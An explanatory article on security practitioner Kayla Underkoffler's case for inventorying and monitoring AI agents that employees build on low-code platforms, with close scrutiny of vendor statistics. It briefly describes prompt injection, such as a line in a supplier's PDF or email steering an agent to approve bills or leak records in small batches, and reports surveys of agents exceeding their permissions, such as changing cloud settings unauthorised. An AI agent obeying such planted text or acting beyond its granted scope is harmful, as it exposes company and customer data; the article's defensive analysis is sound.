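# Kayla Underkoffler on governing AI agents built by business users

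## Who is Kayla Underkoffler, and what problem does she write about?

Kayla Underkoffler is an American security practitioner who writes and speaks about the AI agents that office workers build for themselves. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps and act through tools, such as reading files, sending mail or changing records. Building one used to take programmers, but someone in finance or human resources can now do it on a low-code platform, where people build applications, automations or agents from menus and plain-language instructions, with little or no programming. The security trade calls employees outside IT who build software for their own work citizen developers. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software security flaws, traces the term to the research firm Gartner in 2009.

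Since 2025 Underkoffler has argued that the building of AI agents by business users has outpaced the checks companies apply to professionally written software. She wants companies to let employees keep building agents, but to keep a list of them, start from safe settings and monitor what the agents do. She also wants standards bodies and governments to write rules suited to these agents.

### From the Marine Corps to Zenity

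Before working in security, Underkoffler spent four years in the Quantico Marine Corps Band, according to Dark Reading's profile of her. She told Briones in *Hack My Career*, a series of staff interviews from HackerOne, her employer at the time, that she began a business degree after the Marines and switched to management information systems with a minor in cybersecurity. She then interned at a manufacturer in Pennsylvania and at a non-profit technology hub for Special Operations Command in Tampa before taking a job at Disney.

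At Disney, she worked in security operations, which involves monitoring systems and responding to incidents, for the Parks and Resorts segment. Her manager then put her in charge of the vulnerability scanner, a tool that probes computers for known weaknesses. Colleagues blamed the scanner whenever anything broke, and she told Briones she felt stuck between providing a mandatory service and "being hated for breaking things". She said she eventually won their trust. The experience may partly explain why she later insisted that security teams should not act as blockers.

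Underkoffler entered crowdsourced security, in which companies invite outside hackers to report flaws, often for a reward, when she joined HackerOne. She led the team behind the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software. In May 2024 the US General Services Administration appointed her to the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee (HackerOne, 2024), which advises on FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services.

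By April 2025 she had moved to Zenity, a company based in Tel Aviv and New York. Zenity's author page listed her as a lead security engineer in the office of the chief technology officer. By November 2025 Zenity called her Director of AI Security, and Infosecurity Magazine lists her as Director of AI Security and Policy Advocacy. She appears to still hold that post, as there is no public sign of a move.

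Zenity sells the kind of product she recommends. It launched in April 2021 with a security and governance platform for low-code development, and its product page, *Citizen Development*, advertises security for the agents she writes about. In August 2026, when it had 230 employees, the company raised $125 million, Gordon (2026) reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*. A Zenity job advertisement, *CTO Office Team Member*, puts total funding above $180 million and lists Microsoft's venture fund M12 among the investors. Microsoft makes Copilot Studio, one of the main platforms for building such agents. Zenity therefore benefits both from companies' worry about employee-built agents and from their continued use of them.

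None of this makes her wrong, but it matters more for some of her claims than for others. Anyone can check her account of how a platform works against the platform itself, but outsiders cannot inspect the figures she takes from Zenity's customers. Those customers also probably have more stray agents than most firms, since they pay for a tool to find them. Her recommendations need the most scrutiny where a cheaper remedy exists, such as turning off agent building for staff who have no use for it. OWASP's list of citizen development risks is not fully independent of Zenity either, because Underkoffler is one of its two contributors and Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, is among its reviewers.

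### How a business user builds an agent

The SC Media commentary *How to manage the growing influence of ‘Citizen Developers’* opens with a typical case in which a business analyst builds a small AI workflow to reconcile invoices overnight. It works, the finance department builds more, and soon dozens of automations are moving data between applications across the company.

On Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce Agentforce, the analyst's work would go roughly like this (the vocabulary differs between the two products, the sequence much less):

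1. The analyst describes the job in ordinary language, for example "compare each new invoice with its purchase order and flag any mismatch". These become the standing instructions for a language model.
2. The analyst chooses what the agent may read, such as a folder of purchase orders or a set of customer records.
3. The analyst adds tools through connectors, which are ready-made links to mail, databases and other business systems. Each connector needs a sign-in, and often the analyst's own is the quickest to hand.
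4. The analyst decides what sets the agent off: a colleague's question, an incoming email or a time of day.
5. The analyst tries a few examples in a test window, publishes the agent and shares it with a team or with the whole company.

After the analyst signs in during the third step, the platform stores a token so that the agent can keep using the mailbox or database without the analyst signing in again. This token is a non-human identity, which is an account, token or key that lets software sign in to a system. If the analyst used a personal login, colleagues who use the agent may reach the data with the analyst's permissions, and OWASP warns that the logs will then record all the activity as one person's.

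A professional team would have put four checks between the idea and the working agent. In a design review, before anyone builds the system, someone asks what data it will touch and what could go wrong. No one else reviews the analyst's design. In a code review, a second programmer reads the work, usually with help from automatic scanners. With agents like the analyst's, security teams have no code to scan, as Zenity points out on its product page.

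The analyst still does a little testing, trying some ordinary invoices and looking at whether the answers seem right, but doesn't feed the system wrong or hostile inputs as professional testers do. This is because people without security training tend to assume that whatever a platform generates or offers ready-made is safe, a habit OWASP calls "blind trust."

Release approval, in which someone other than the author decides when a change goes live, often disappears. On low-code platforms, each "save" can amount to an update, according to OWASP, and some platforms show developers only the current version. An analyst who breaks something on one of those platforms has no earlier version to go back to.

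These gaps are defaults, and a company can close some of them. Administrators can restrict connectors or require approval before an agent goes out to the whole company. In *Citizen Development Moves Too Fast for Its Own Good*, Bargury (2024) accepted that low-code building does not really follow the professional development cycle, but thought selective review was feasible where it matters, such as when an automation uses outside data sources or vendors. Microsoft, whose staff have made almost 2 million apps, automations and agents, has gone further and tried to give that work a secure development process. A Microsoft security architect and Bargury describe the attempt in Zenity Labs' *Scaling AppSec With an SDL for Citizen Development*.

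Gaps that nobody has closed often lead to shadow AI, meaning AI tools and agents that people in an organisation use or build without the knowledge or review of its IT and security staff. In her 2026 post on agent inventories for Zenity, Underkoffler calls it "the new shadow IT", after the earlier practice of signing up for unapproved software. She thinks shadow AI is different in kind. Security staff could predict that an employee with a personal file-sharing account would transfer files. But an agent with broad permissions can read sensitive data in one system, carry out a transaction in another and trigger further processes in a third, all in one session with no person involved.

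That contrast holds for agents with broad permissions. An agent that only answers questions from one folder of documents is much closer to the old file-sharing case, and the main question is still who can see the folder. How serious the problem is at a company therefore depends on what its agents can access and do, not just on how many it has.

### The three themes of her 2025 post

Underkoffler set out three themes for Zenity's policy work in *Securing Agentic AI and Citizen Development Starts with Policy and Standards*. She writes as "we", on the company's behalf, so the post presents Zenity's programme as well as her own argument.

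Business users know their own work better than any central IT department does, and citizen development lets them use low-code tools to put that knowledge into software. Underkoffler credits this with "massive operational gains across industries", though she gives no figures. In the same passage she lists the problems it brings: shadow AI, unrecorded applications, and weaknesses that traditional security tools miss. She concludes that companies need strong security foundations for citizen development if adoption is to continue.

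Underkoffler considers defence in depth essential, meaning several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets the next. Her main reason is prompt injection, in which someone places text in what an agent reads and the agent follows it as an instruction. O'Reilly compares it to a stranger slipping an employee a note that tells them to ignore their instructions, and the employee obeying. For the invoice agent, the note could be a line in a supplier's PDF telling it to approve the bill. Underkoffler grants that companies may never eliminate prompt injection, so filtering at the edge of the network is not enough. She wants security teams to watch how agents behave and to defend at every layer.

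Two other layers recur in her field: an agent inventory and security posture management. An agent inventory is a continuously updated record of every agent in an organisation, with its owner, purpose, permissions and connections. Security posture management means continuously checking how systems are configured and shared and what permissions they have, and correcting whatever breaks policy. In the invoice agent's case, the security team could use the inventory to see that the agent exists and who is responsible for it, and posture management would detect it if the analyst had mistakenly shared the agent with the whole company.

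**Agents are a new kind of insider.** Security models have long treated applications, machines and human users separately, but agents combine elements of all three. They work inside the company with access that someone granted them, and they make some decisions on their own. Many large companies already run insider threat programmes to detect harm done by people with legitimate access. Underkoffler wants these programmes to cover agents too, and suggests monitoring agents "potentially even more rigorously than human users". The comparison with human insiders is more useful for access than for motive. A human insider may leak files for money or because of a grievance, while an agent may do so because it read a PDF containing malicious instructions. Underkoffler allows for this difference in Zenity's *Bridging Innovation and Policy*, where she asks for new models of agent behaviour as well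 as the inclusion of agents in existing programmes.

Only the theme of citizen development is specific to business users. Prompt injection and insider-like access are just as much a problem for agents written by a team of engineers. But a business user who builds an agent is less likely to know about either danger, and nobody else has reviewed the agent before it goes live. Underkoffler's case for treating these agents as a separate problem rests more on those missing checks than on any new form of attack.

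Underkoffler argues for restoring checks on these agents, not for banning them. In *Bridging Innovation and Policy*, she describes conversations that focused on how security helps organisations adopt AI, and she reports a shared view that adoption would slow or stop without basic guidelines. Bargury makes the practical argument that if controls create too much friction, a company loses the productivity it wanted or its people find ways around them. A ban could therefore produce more shadow AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives similar advice, arguing that the places where shadow agents appear are also producing real business value.

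The workaround argument is plausible, but neither Bargury nor Underkoffler gives a figure for how many employees would evade a ban. A company could also choose a middle course, letting all staff build agents that read documents but only trained staff build agents that send mail or change records. Bargury proposes something similar, with automatic guardrails that activate when a builder leaves an approved zone.

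### Her posts and talks, 2025 to 2026

Most of Zenity's copies of her posts are undated, so the order below follows her author page. The months for the June 2025 and May 2026 posts come from SecuritySenses, a site that republishes security companies' blogs.

| Date | Post or talk | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | *Bridging Innovation and Policy* | Her first Washington post, on two days of meetings with members of Congress |
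| First half of 2025 | *Securing Agentic AI and Citizen Development Starts with Policy and Standards* | The three themes |
| 7–10 April 2025 | "Securing Citizen Developers", at VulnCon in North Carolina | Applications that staff outside IT build on low-code platforms |
| 25 April 2025 | A talk of the same title, at BSides Harrisburg | As above |
| June 2025 | *AI Agents Take DC* | Washington's growing interest in agent security |
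| After 23 July 2025 | Post on America's AI Action Plan | What the White House plan means for builders and buyers |
| October 2025 | Post on the AI Agent Security Summit in San Francisco | An event of Zenity's on 8 October, which she hosted |
| 7 November 2025 | "Ultimate Build Power, Itty Bitty Security Controls", at OWASP Global AppSec US | OWASP's new list of citizen developer risks |
| Late 2025 | Post on OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A separate list, for agents in general |
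| May 2026 | *Your AI Agent Inventory Is Incomplete* | Finding and recording every agent |

Her subject widened over this period. Her April 2025 talks were about citizen developers and the applications they make. Her May 2026 post covers several sources of unrecorded agents, including employees working in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, development teams that write their own, and software vendors that add agents to products a company already uses, sometimes switched on by default. Her intended readers also changed. In the early posts she describes conversations with legislators, while in the 2026 post she advises heads of security on how to present the risk to their boards.

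## How do agents built by employees expose company data?

Underkoffler argues that shadow AI differs in kind from the old shadow IT because more can go wrong. An employee with a personal file-sharing account could lose the files they moved, which was roughly the worst case. In her 2026 inventory post for Zenity, she writes that the worst case for an agent that works across several systems is "a compromised business process".

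Ordinary low-code automations could already work across several systems. The bigger change is that an agent chooses its steps while it runs, partly based on the text it reads. A reviewer can therefore list what an agent's permissions allow, but not everything it will do, as they could with an older automation. In SC Media UK's *Why Firms Can’t Ignore Agentic AI*, Bharat Mistry of the security company Trend Micro gives the example of a marketing team that connects an unapproved assistant to Salesforce to manage sales leads and ends up exposing or overwriting customer data. A file-sharing app could have leaked a copy of that data but not overwritten the originals.

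Employee-built agents may be easier to deal with than older shadow IT in one respect. Bargury (2024), in *To Map Shadow IT, Follow Citizen Developers*, pointed out that business users who build automations are writing down work they used to do by copying and pasting between systems. Security staff can follow those automations to the software the business relies on. He stressed that this helps only if the company also manages the new risks. His argument works best for agents on a platform the company administers, and much less well for an assistant that an employee signed up for elsewhere.

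### An illustrative case: the sales agent

Each step in this hypothetical example uses an ordinary feature of low-code platforms. A company has 5,000 employees, and 40 of them, all in sales, are allowed to open the customer records.

1. A sales employee builds an agent to answer questions such as "when does this customer's contract end?" and connects it to the customer records with their own login.
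2. The platform stores a token, so the agent can now read whatever the employee can read, whoever is asking.
3. Colleagues in support like the agent, and the employee shares it with the whole company because that is quicker than naming people one by one.
4. Someone in the warehouse asks the agent for the phone numbers and discounts of the ten largest customers. The customer database would have refused this person, but the agent looks up the answer and gives it.
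5. The database logs a read by the sales employee.

The records are now open to 5,000 people instead of 40, though no one attacked the system and nothing malfunctioned. This happened because the employee shared the agent and the agent used the employee's login for everyone. Had the agent stayed private, that login would have exposed nothing new, and had each user needed to sign in with their own account, the warehouse worker's request would have failed. The database checked the sales employee's permissions, but nothing checked the warehouse worker's.

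Borrowed access of this kind seems to be common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), more than half of respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for humans or other systems, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey collected opinions rather than measuring permissions, and it is distributed by Aembit, which sells access controls for software. Employees may let agents use their own logins partly because doing so takes about a minute. At 43% of organisations, arranging sign-in and credentials for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering work, according to results from the same survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

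Zenity largely blames the sharing step on the platforms' default permissions, which it says make it easy to build things that are over-shared or require no sign-in. An agent with no sign-in could be worse than the sales agent, since people outside the company might reach it too.

### Tokens and trials that outlive their purpose

Underkoffler notes that every connection an employee makes from an AI tool to Slack, Google Drive or Salesforce adds another token like the sales agent's. Depending on the platform, such a token may keep working after the employee changes jobs, and security staff are unlikely to cancel a token they don't know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance access survey, a third of respondents were unsure how often their organisation replaces agents' credentials, and 9% said it rarely or never does.

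Underkoffler writes that such credentials are "almost never" added to a central inventory. The survey figure she cites, that just over 16% of organisations don't track the creation of AI-related identities, is too low to establish this. She could still be right about the tokens that business users create, because many of the other organisations may track only some AI-related identities.

Abandoned trials keep their access in the same way. Underkoffler's example is a developer's proof of concept from six months ago that is still running, has kept its permissions and has no recorded owner. The Paypers reported from a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey that only 21% of organisations have a formal process for retiring agents. The survey used the term "retirement debt" for the resulting build-up of unretired agents. Old credentials are not mainly an AI problem, though. Cabra (2025), in *What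 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, reported that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud systems were between five and ten years old, older than the current generation of agents.

### Where an attacker comes in

Prompt injection lets an outsider use the access that the builder gave the agent. If the sales agent also read incoming email and followed an instruction in a stranger's message, it would do so with the sales employee's permissions. For company boards, Underkoffler describes an attacker who uses an agent with broad access to customer records to take them slowly, in batches too small to trigger alerts about data leaving the company.

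Ordinary identity checks may not detect a compromised agent. The SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, explains that such an agent can present a valid identity and a trusted device, so its malicious request passes every check.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives some evidence of how often this happens. It covers 600 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, did the fieldwork. Of these organisations, 13% reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications. Within that group, 17%, or about 13 organisations, reported prompt injection, while 30% reported compromised apps, plug-ins or other supplied components. Far fewer companies were running agents then, so the share reporting prompt injection may well have changed.

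### Checking the figures in her inventory post

According to the summary that opens Underkoffler's post, Fortune 50 companies, the fifty largest in the United States by revenue, have over 150,000 resources connected to agents and automations, and staff other than professional developers built 82% of them. A reader would take this to mean that business users built about 123,000 of them.

The body of the post doesn't support that reading. The 150,000 resources come from financial services firms. The 82% comes from pharmaceutical firms, which found over 2,000 instances of agents shared across the whole organisation, and 82% of those is about 1,640. The summary combines findings from two industries, so the count it implies is about 75 times too large. Even the separate figures are hard to use, since Underkoffler doesn't give the number of firms, explain what counts as a resource, or say whether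 150,000 is one company's total or several companies' combined.

The pharmaceutical figure is still the more interesting of the two because it concerns the same company-wide sharing as the sales example. It would be more useful with a count of how many of those 2,000 agents ran on their builder's login, since an agent shared with everyone is harmless if it only gives out information like the canteen menu.

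**Entro Security found 144 non-human identities for every human** when it analysed 27 million such identities in the first half of 2025. Entro sells tools for managing these identities, and Cabra, its director of product marketing, says the data reflect its own customers. The number of non-human identities rose 44%, a figure Underkoffler mistakenly gives for the ratio. The ratio rose 56%, from the 92 to 1 that Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives for a year earlier. Together, these figures imply that the number of human users fell by about 8%. That seems unlikely at growing companies, so my guess is that Entro's mix of customers changed, which may also explain some of the reported growth.

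Other vendors report different ratios. An article from O'Reilly cites 45 to 1 from Rubrik Zero Labs and 82 to 1 from CyberArk, and Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109 to 1. Non-human identities probably do outnumber human ones, but a threefold spread suggests that the vendors are counting different things or looking at different kinds of company. The ratios also include every service account and software key, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so they don't measure how many agents a company has.

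Underkoffler cites the figure of **97% with excessive privileges** shortly after the 144 to 1 ratio, but it comes from an earlier Entro study. Entro Security (2024) announced the figure in a press release, which said the study drew on customer data, published industry reports and surveys of professionals. In the study itself, *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity*, Entro gives 90% for tokens, sets no test for what counts as excessive, and concedes that the customer data may be biased.

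The later Entro study, the source of the 144 to 1 ratio, has a much lower figure than 97%. Cabra reports that nearly 9% of the non-human identities in Amazon's cloud had more access than they used. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 9% covers one cloud provider and the 97% covers everything, and Cabra adds that less careful companies would probably do worse. I would still put little weight on the 97%, because unlike the 9% it has no stated definition.

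### The $4.88 million breach

Underkoffler wrongly says that IBM's 2025 report found average breach costs of $4.88 million among organisations "using AI extensively in security operations". IBM's *Escalating Data Breach Disruption Pushes Costs to New Highs* (2024) gives that figure as the average for all breaches in the 2024 edition. In the 2025 edition, extensive users of AI in security had much lower breach costs than non-users. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) gives the 2026 average.

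| Breaches covered | Edition | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2024 | $4.88 million |
| All | 2025 | $4.44 million |
| Organisations using AI extensively in security | 2025 | $3.62 million |
| Organisations using no AI in security | 2025 | $5.52 million |
| Breaches involving shadow AI | 2025 | $4.63 million |
| All | 2026 | $4.99 million |

This may be an honest mistake, because one chart in IBM's 2025 report has the label "USD 4.88M breach average", apparently left over from the year before.

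The corrected figure wouldn't help Underkoffler's argument, because "AI in security operations" means the tools defenders use to spot and contain attacks, not agents built by someone in sales. She also expected the cost to rise as agents gain access to more sensitive systems. The overall average did rise in 2026, but IBM's account of the AI-enabled attacks behind the most expensive breaches mostly covers deepfake impersonation and malware.

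IBM's results on shadow AI are closer to her subject. A fifth of the organisations in the 2025 report had a security incident involving shadow AI, and those breaches cost about $200,000 more than average. The $670,000 figure that IBM advertised more widely is the difference in breach costs between organisations with a lot of shadow AI and those with little or none. Companies with a lot of it may be worse at security overall, so the gap doesn't show that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the share of incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled to 43% by the 2026 edition.

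That is a large increase, but IBM defines shadow AI as any use of AI without the employer's approval or oversight, which includes pasting a customer list into a public chatbot as well as building an agent. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) also claims that ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached, but IBM studies only organisations that have had a breach, so the claim goes beyond its sample.

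### The survey Zenity paid for

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (April 2026) reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions and 47% had a security incident involving an agent. Its survey drew 445 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. According to the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), Zenity commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

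The 53% said agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% said "never", and the remaining 39% gave some other answer. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, said that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", but I don't think violations that happen "occasionally" are routine.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as a violation. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an agent meant to resolve IT tickets that changes cloud settings without authorisation while trying to fix a problem. That is a failure of control, but it doesn't necessarily expose any data. The sales agent does expose data, but it uses only the access its builder gave it, so some respondents might not have called that a violation.

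The headline figure of 47% has a similar weakness because it doesn't separate serious incidents from trivial ones. Respondents may also have missed some incidents, as only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. And the survey isn't mainly about business users. Respondents most often named IT (53%) and security (37%) as departments using agents, followed by customer service and engineering at 34% each.

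Other vendor-backed surveys found similar problems at different rates. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, 65% of organisations reported an agent incident in the past year, and 82% had discovered an agent or workflow that IT or security didn't know about. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, 65% had seen agents act out of scope but only 29% reported a measurable impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Based on these surveys, I think agent trouble is common at the companies that answer them, but I wouldn't rely on any one percentage.

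### Without the vendor figures

There is little evidence from people with nothing to sell. The closest is probably the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of over 500 security professionals. SANS sells training, not agent security software, though vendors often sponsor its surveys. The survey found that 74% of organisations were already using agents or automations that need credentials, and 76% reported growth in non-human identities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. These figures support Underkoffler's view that agents and their credentials are spreading, but they don't measure how many agents business users built or how much data leaked through them.

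Underkoffler's account of how exposure happens therefore depends on how platforms handle logins and sharing, and the vendor figures supply only her estimates of scale, frequency and price. A company can test the account without buying anything. An administrator can build the sales agent with a few made-up customer records, share it, and then use a login without database access to ask it for one of the records.

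## What does she tell organisations to do, and does it work?

Underkoffler tells organisations to start by finding their agents. In her 2026 inventory post for Zenity, she reasons that nobody can respond to an agent they haven't discovered. In Zenity's *AI Agents Take DC* (2025), she put the inventory second of five steps, after writing down which uses of agents the company approves and before secure templates, monitoring and insider threat programmes. The newer order suits a company whose staff have already built agents, since a list of approved uses won't reveal them.

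Great American Insurance Company's experience supports starting with a search. The company thought it had a few hundred automations, then discovered thousands, many of them built by staff with little security training. Tim Lange, a senior vice president in its information security group, described this on a webcast. *Empowering without exposing*, Brenner's summary of the webcast, gives no exact counts. SC Media ran the webcast with a sponsor, and Lange's fellow guest was a co-founder of Nokod, which competes with Zenity. Still, an insurer has little reason to exaggerate how many automations it had missed.

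### The inventory record

Underkoffler's 2025 list asks for each agent's function, model and integrations. Zenity's *AI Agent Governance Is Now a CISO-Level Priority*, a checklist for heads of security, adds the owner, the environment the agent runs in, the identity it inherits and the routes by which it reaches data. For the hypothetical sales agent, which opened customer records meant for 40 people to all 5,000 employees, a record could look like this:

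| Field | Entry | Where the entry comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Answers questions about customers' contracts | Scan, confirmed by the owner |
| Builder | A sales employee | Scan |
| Business owner | The head of sales | A person |
| Platform and model | Copilot Studio and the model chosen there | Scan |
| Connections | Customer records | Scan |
| Identity it uses | The builder's login, through a stored token | Scan |
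| Who can use it | All 5,000 employees | Scan |
| Who should use it | The 40 sales staff | A person |

A scanner with administrator access to the platform can read most of these settings. It has to keep running, because an employee can build an agent privately one day and share it with everyone the next. But no scan can establish who should be responsible for the agent or who should use it. Someone has to ask, because without those answers the security team can't tell that 5,000 users is a mistake.

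### Sorting what turns up

Underkoffler expects the search to produce three groups: known agents that stay within approved limits, known agents whose permissions or settings break policy, and unknown agents that never had a security review. She writes that each group needs a different response, without spelling the responses out. Her other advice suggests roughly these:

- A known agent within policy keeps running, and the security team monitors it and checks it again when its settings change.
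- For a known agent outside policy, the owner or the security team corrects the particular fault, such as a shared password or an excessive permission.
- When an unknown agent turns up, the security team records it, finds an owner and checks its purpose against the approved uses. It then belongs in one of the other two groups, or the team switches it off.

The sales agent would start as unknown. Once the team had filled in its record, the agent would count as known but outside policy, because it hands out customer records using its builder's login. The team could make each user sign in with their own account or limit sharing to the 40 sales staff. Either change would cut off the colleagues in support who rely on the agent, so someone would have to decide whether support should see those records. After that, the agent could go back into use.

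An agent is "unknown" if the security team has no record of it, which doesn't show how dangerous it is. An unrecorded agent that gives out the canteen menu may be less urgent than a fully documented one that pays invoices. A company that finds thousands of agents therefore needs a second ranking. Ranking by the importance of the system each one connects to didn't help Microsoft much when it cleaned up its own employees' apps and automations, because SharePoint alone had 1.35 million connections, Don Willits, a Microsoft security architect, and Bargury write in their Zenity Labs account. They instead ran campaigns by type of flaw, such as guest access, oversharing and passwords written into apps.

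### Owners, templates and monitoring

Underkoffler wants every agent in the inventory to have a named business owner, which she points out requires no capital spending. The owner doesn't have to be the builder, and probably shouldn't be if the builder is likely to change jobs. Naming owners helps less if one manager is nominally responsible for 200 agents they have never opened.

For each approved use, she asks the company to document the data an agent may reach, its permissions and the business result it should produce, so that the security team can compare the inventory against this record. She also wants templates and configuration guidelines for business users as well as developers. A template for the sales agent would have each user sign in separately and limit sharing to a named group, so the employee would have had to do extra work to expose the records. Employees can ignore an optional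 template, though, so a default setting on the platform is stronger because it also covers people who never read the guidelines.

Underkoffler recommends monitoring agents as they run by logging their actions, looking for anomalies, and feeding the results into the systems where security staff already collect alerts. The logs need to identify the person making the request, which the sales agent's database didn't do. Okta, which sells identity management, recommends recording which agent acted, on whose behalf and on what resource.

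Zenity also warns in its checklist that logging alone isn't governance, since an agent can act across several systems in seconds, and calls for checks before an action completes. A company might accept finding out afterwards what an agent did if it only looks things up, but an agent that sends money or deletes records needs a check that can stop it.

### Agents as "digital employees"

Underkoffler's final step is to bring agents into insider threat programmes and treat them as "digital employees", with access policies, limited privileges and monitoring. The comparison is partly useful, because a new employee normally gets a defined job, the access it requires and a manager, while many employee-built agents get none of these.

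However, insider threat programmes can't treat agents simply as additional employees because, as Underkoffler notes in her first Washington post for Zenity, agents often take on the identity of a human user. If thousands of colleagues ask the agent questions through the sales employee's login, that employee could appear to be stealing the customer database. The company has to separate the two identities before it can judge the behaviour of either.

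When an employee resigns, HR tells IT to close their accounts, but nothing comparable happens when a team loses interest in an agent. Okta similarly says that employees appear in HR systems and directories, while agents have no central register. An agent's normal behaviour is also harder to establish. An analyst can compare a payroll clerk's activity with last month's, but an agent's builder can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon and make last month's pattern useless for comparison.

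A company can't deter an agent with the threat of dismissal, so responsibility has to stay with a person. But it can pause an agent without notice, read its full instructions and test it on made-up records, none of which it could do with an employee. A security team that took the employee comparison too literally might neglect these ordinary software practices.

### A second chance for "shift left"

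Security staff use "shift left" to mean finding and fixing flaws earlier in development, pictured as a timeline with design on the left and release on the right. Underkoffler thinks the approach has gone badly in ordinary software. In her 2025 post for Zenity about an AI safety meetup in New York, she names the divide between security staff and developers as a leading cause, and she sees a second chance in AI generally if people working on AI safety and people working on security join forces.

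Her April 2025 VulnCon talk, "Securing Citizen Developers: A New Opportunity to Build Safe Applications", applied a similar argument to business users. According to Conference Intel's *Securing Citizen Developers* (2025), she presented citizen development as a "new hope" for building security in earlier, with a strategy centred on the platforms. This summary is machine-written and misspells her name, so its details may be unreliable.

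The best reason to think this attempt could go better is that business users on a low-code platform all build inside one product, where an administrator can change a default once for everybody. A default of separate sign-ins would have protected the customer records, even if the sales employee didn't know why it mattered. Professional teams, by contrast, choose their own languages, libraries and tools, so a security team has to persuade each of them.

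But the divide that Underkoffler blames is wider for business users, who know less about security than programmers do. Bargury (2024), in *What Application Security Within Shadow IT Looks Like*, doubts that explaining injection attacks to them would be a good use of time. Shift left for citizen developers therefore mostly means changing their tools rather than teaching them about security.

Defaults also cover only what the platform controls. Willits found that about 30% of the technical requirements in Microsoft's secure development process apply directly to low-code work. One requirement is to encrypt connections. The platform does this for its own pages, but an employee can still link an app to an outside address that doesn't use encryption.

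### Checking the results

Underkoffler gives one set of results in her inventory post: Fortune 200 consulting organisations working with Zenity cut security violations by 90% "in comparable timeframes", and 95% of high-risk violations were fixed automatically. She doesn't say what the timeframes are comparable to, though the post also advertises a guide with a 12-month roadmap. Zenity's marketing page *Ensure Business Continuity and Minimize Risk* gives the same two figures beside a quotation from what seems to be a single unnamed firm. Neither page gives the period, the starting number of violations or the definition of a violation. Without the starting number, a 90% cut could mean a fall from 200 violations to 20 or from 20,000 to 2,000.

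Underkoffler advises companies to fix shared credentials and name owners, which she says they can do without new tools or capital spending. The post gives the consulting firm's figures straight after this advice, but the firm credits Zenity's product for its results, so they don't show how much those steps achieve on their own.

Microsoft's programme is much better documented. Several accounts describe it, including an abstract on Thinkst's website for a talk at the BlueHat India conference. Two other accounts don't name the company but very probably describe the same programme, since the dates, staffing and size match.

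| Account | Period | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinkst, listing the BlueHat India abstract | First three months of 2024 | Over 50,000 vulnerabilities fixed, 18,000 of them in one night |
| Bargury, on an unnamed team of two | 90 days | 70,000 of 80,000 fixed, or 88% |
| Zenity Labs, the full account | Four months | 95% fixed, with two or three dedicated staff |
| Zenity, on an unnamed Fortune 20 technology firm | Four months | 90% fixed, with two full-time staff |

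Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Scaling AppSec With an SDL for Citizen Development* (2024) dates the four months to the start of 2024 and puts the result at over 95%. The lower figures for three months fit a programme that was still running, but nobody explains why Zenity's marketing page gives 90% for the same four months. The baseline was the existing violations, probably about 80,000. Conference Intel reports that Underkoffler's VulnCon talk used a Microsoft case to claim a 90% cut in risk. If she put it that way, she overstated the result, because Microsoft counted flaws, and a team could fix 1,000 trivial flaws without fixing the one that exposes the customer database.

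The Microsoft team dealt with each violation as follows:

1. Zenity's scanner flagged an app, automation or agent that broke a rule.
2. If the team was confident that a fix wouldn't disrupt the business, its software changed the setting overnight.
3. Otherwise the builder received an email with step-by-step instructions and 30 days to act, with reminders after 14 and 23 days.
4. The builder made the change or gave a business reason for the exception, and either response closed the case.
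5. If the builder did nothing, the team deleted the app.

The 95% therefore appears to combine repairs, exceptions and deletions, and Willits and Bargury don't give the number of each. Willits concedes that people can abuse a system in which they approve their own exceptions. Bargury says the team of two caused no business disruption, though he doesn't explain how anyone checked.

Only 25% of the existing flaws could be fixed automatically, far below the consulting firm's 95%, perhaps because the firm counted only high-risk violations or counted automatic emails as automatic fixes. The share might be low because even an obvious repair can take a useful tool away from someone, as the sales agent example shows.

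The small team also had a lot of help from the builders. If the baseline was 80,000, about 60,000 cases went to them. At ten minutes each, those cases would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of one person's working time. The abstract describes the programme as two years in the making, so the four months of fixing came after long preparation.

Even with these reservations, Microsoft's result is the most convincing one for Underkoffler's approach. It comes from a named company, and Willits describes the method in enough detail for others to copy and criticise. It shows that a large organisation can find and close tens of thousands of flaws in employee-built software without banning it. Neither Willits nor Bargury reports incidents before and after, so the result doesn't show whether fewer records leaked. It is also weak support for shift left, because Microsoft caught most of the flaws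 after employees had published their work.

### Objections to starting with an inventory

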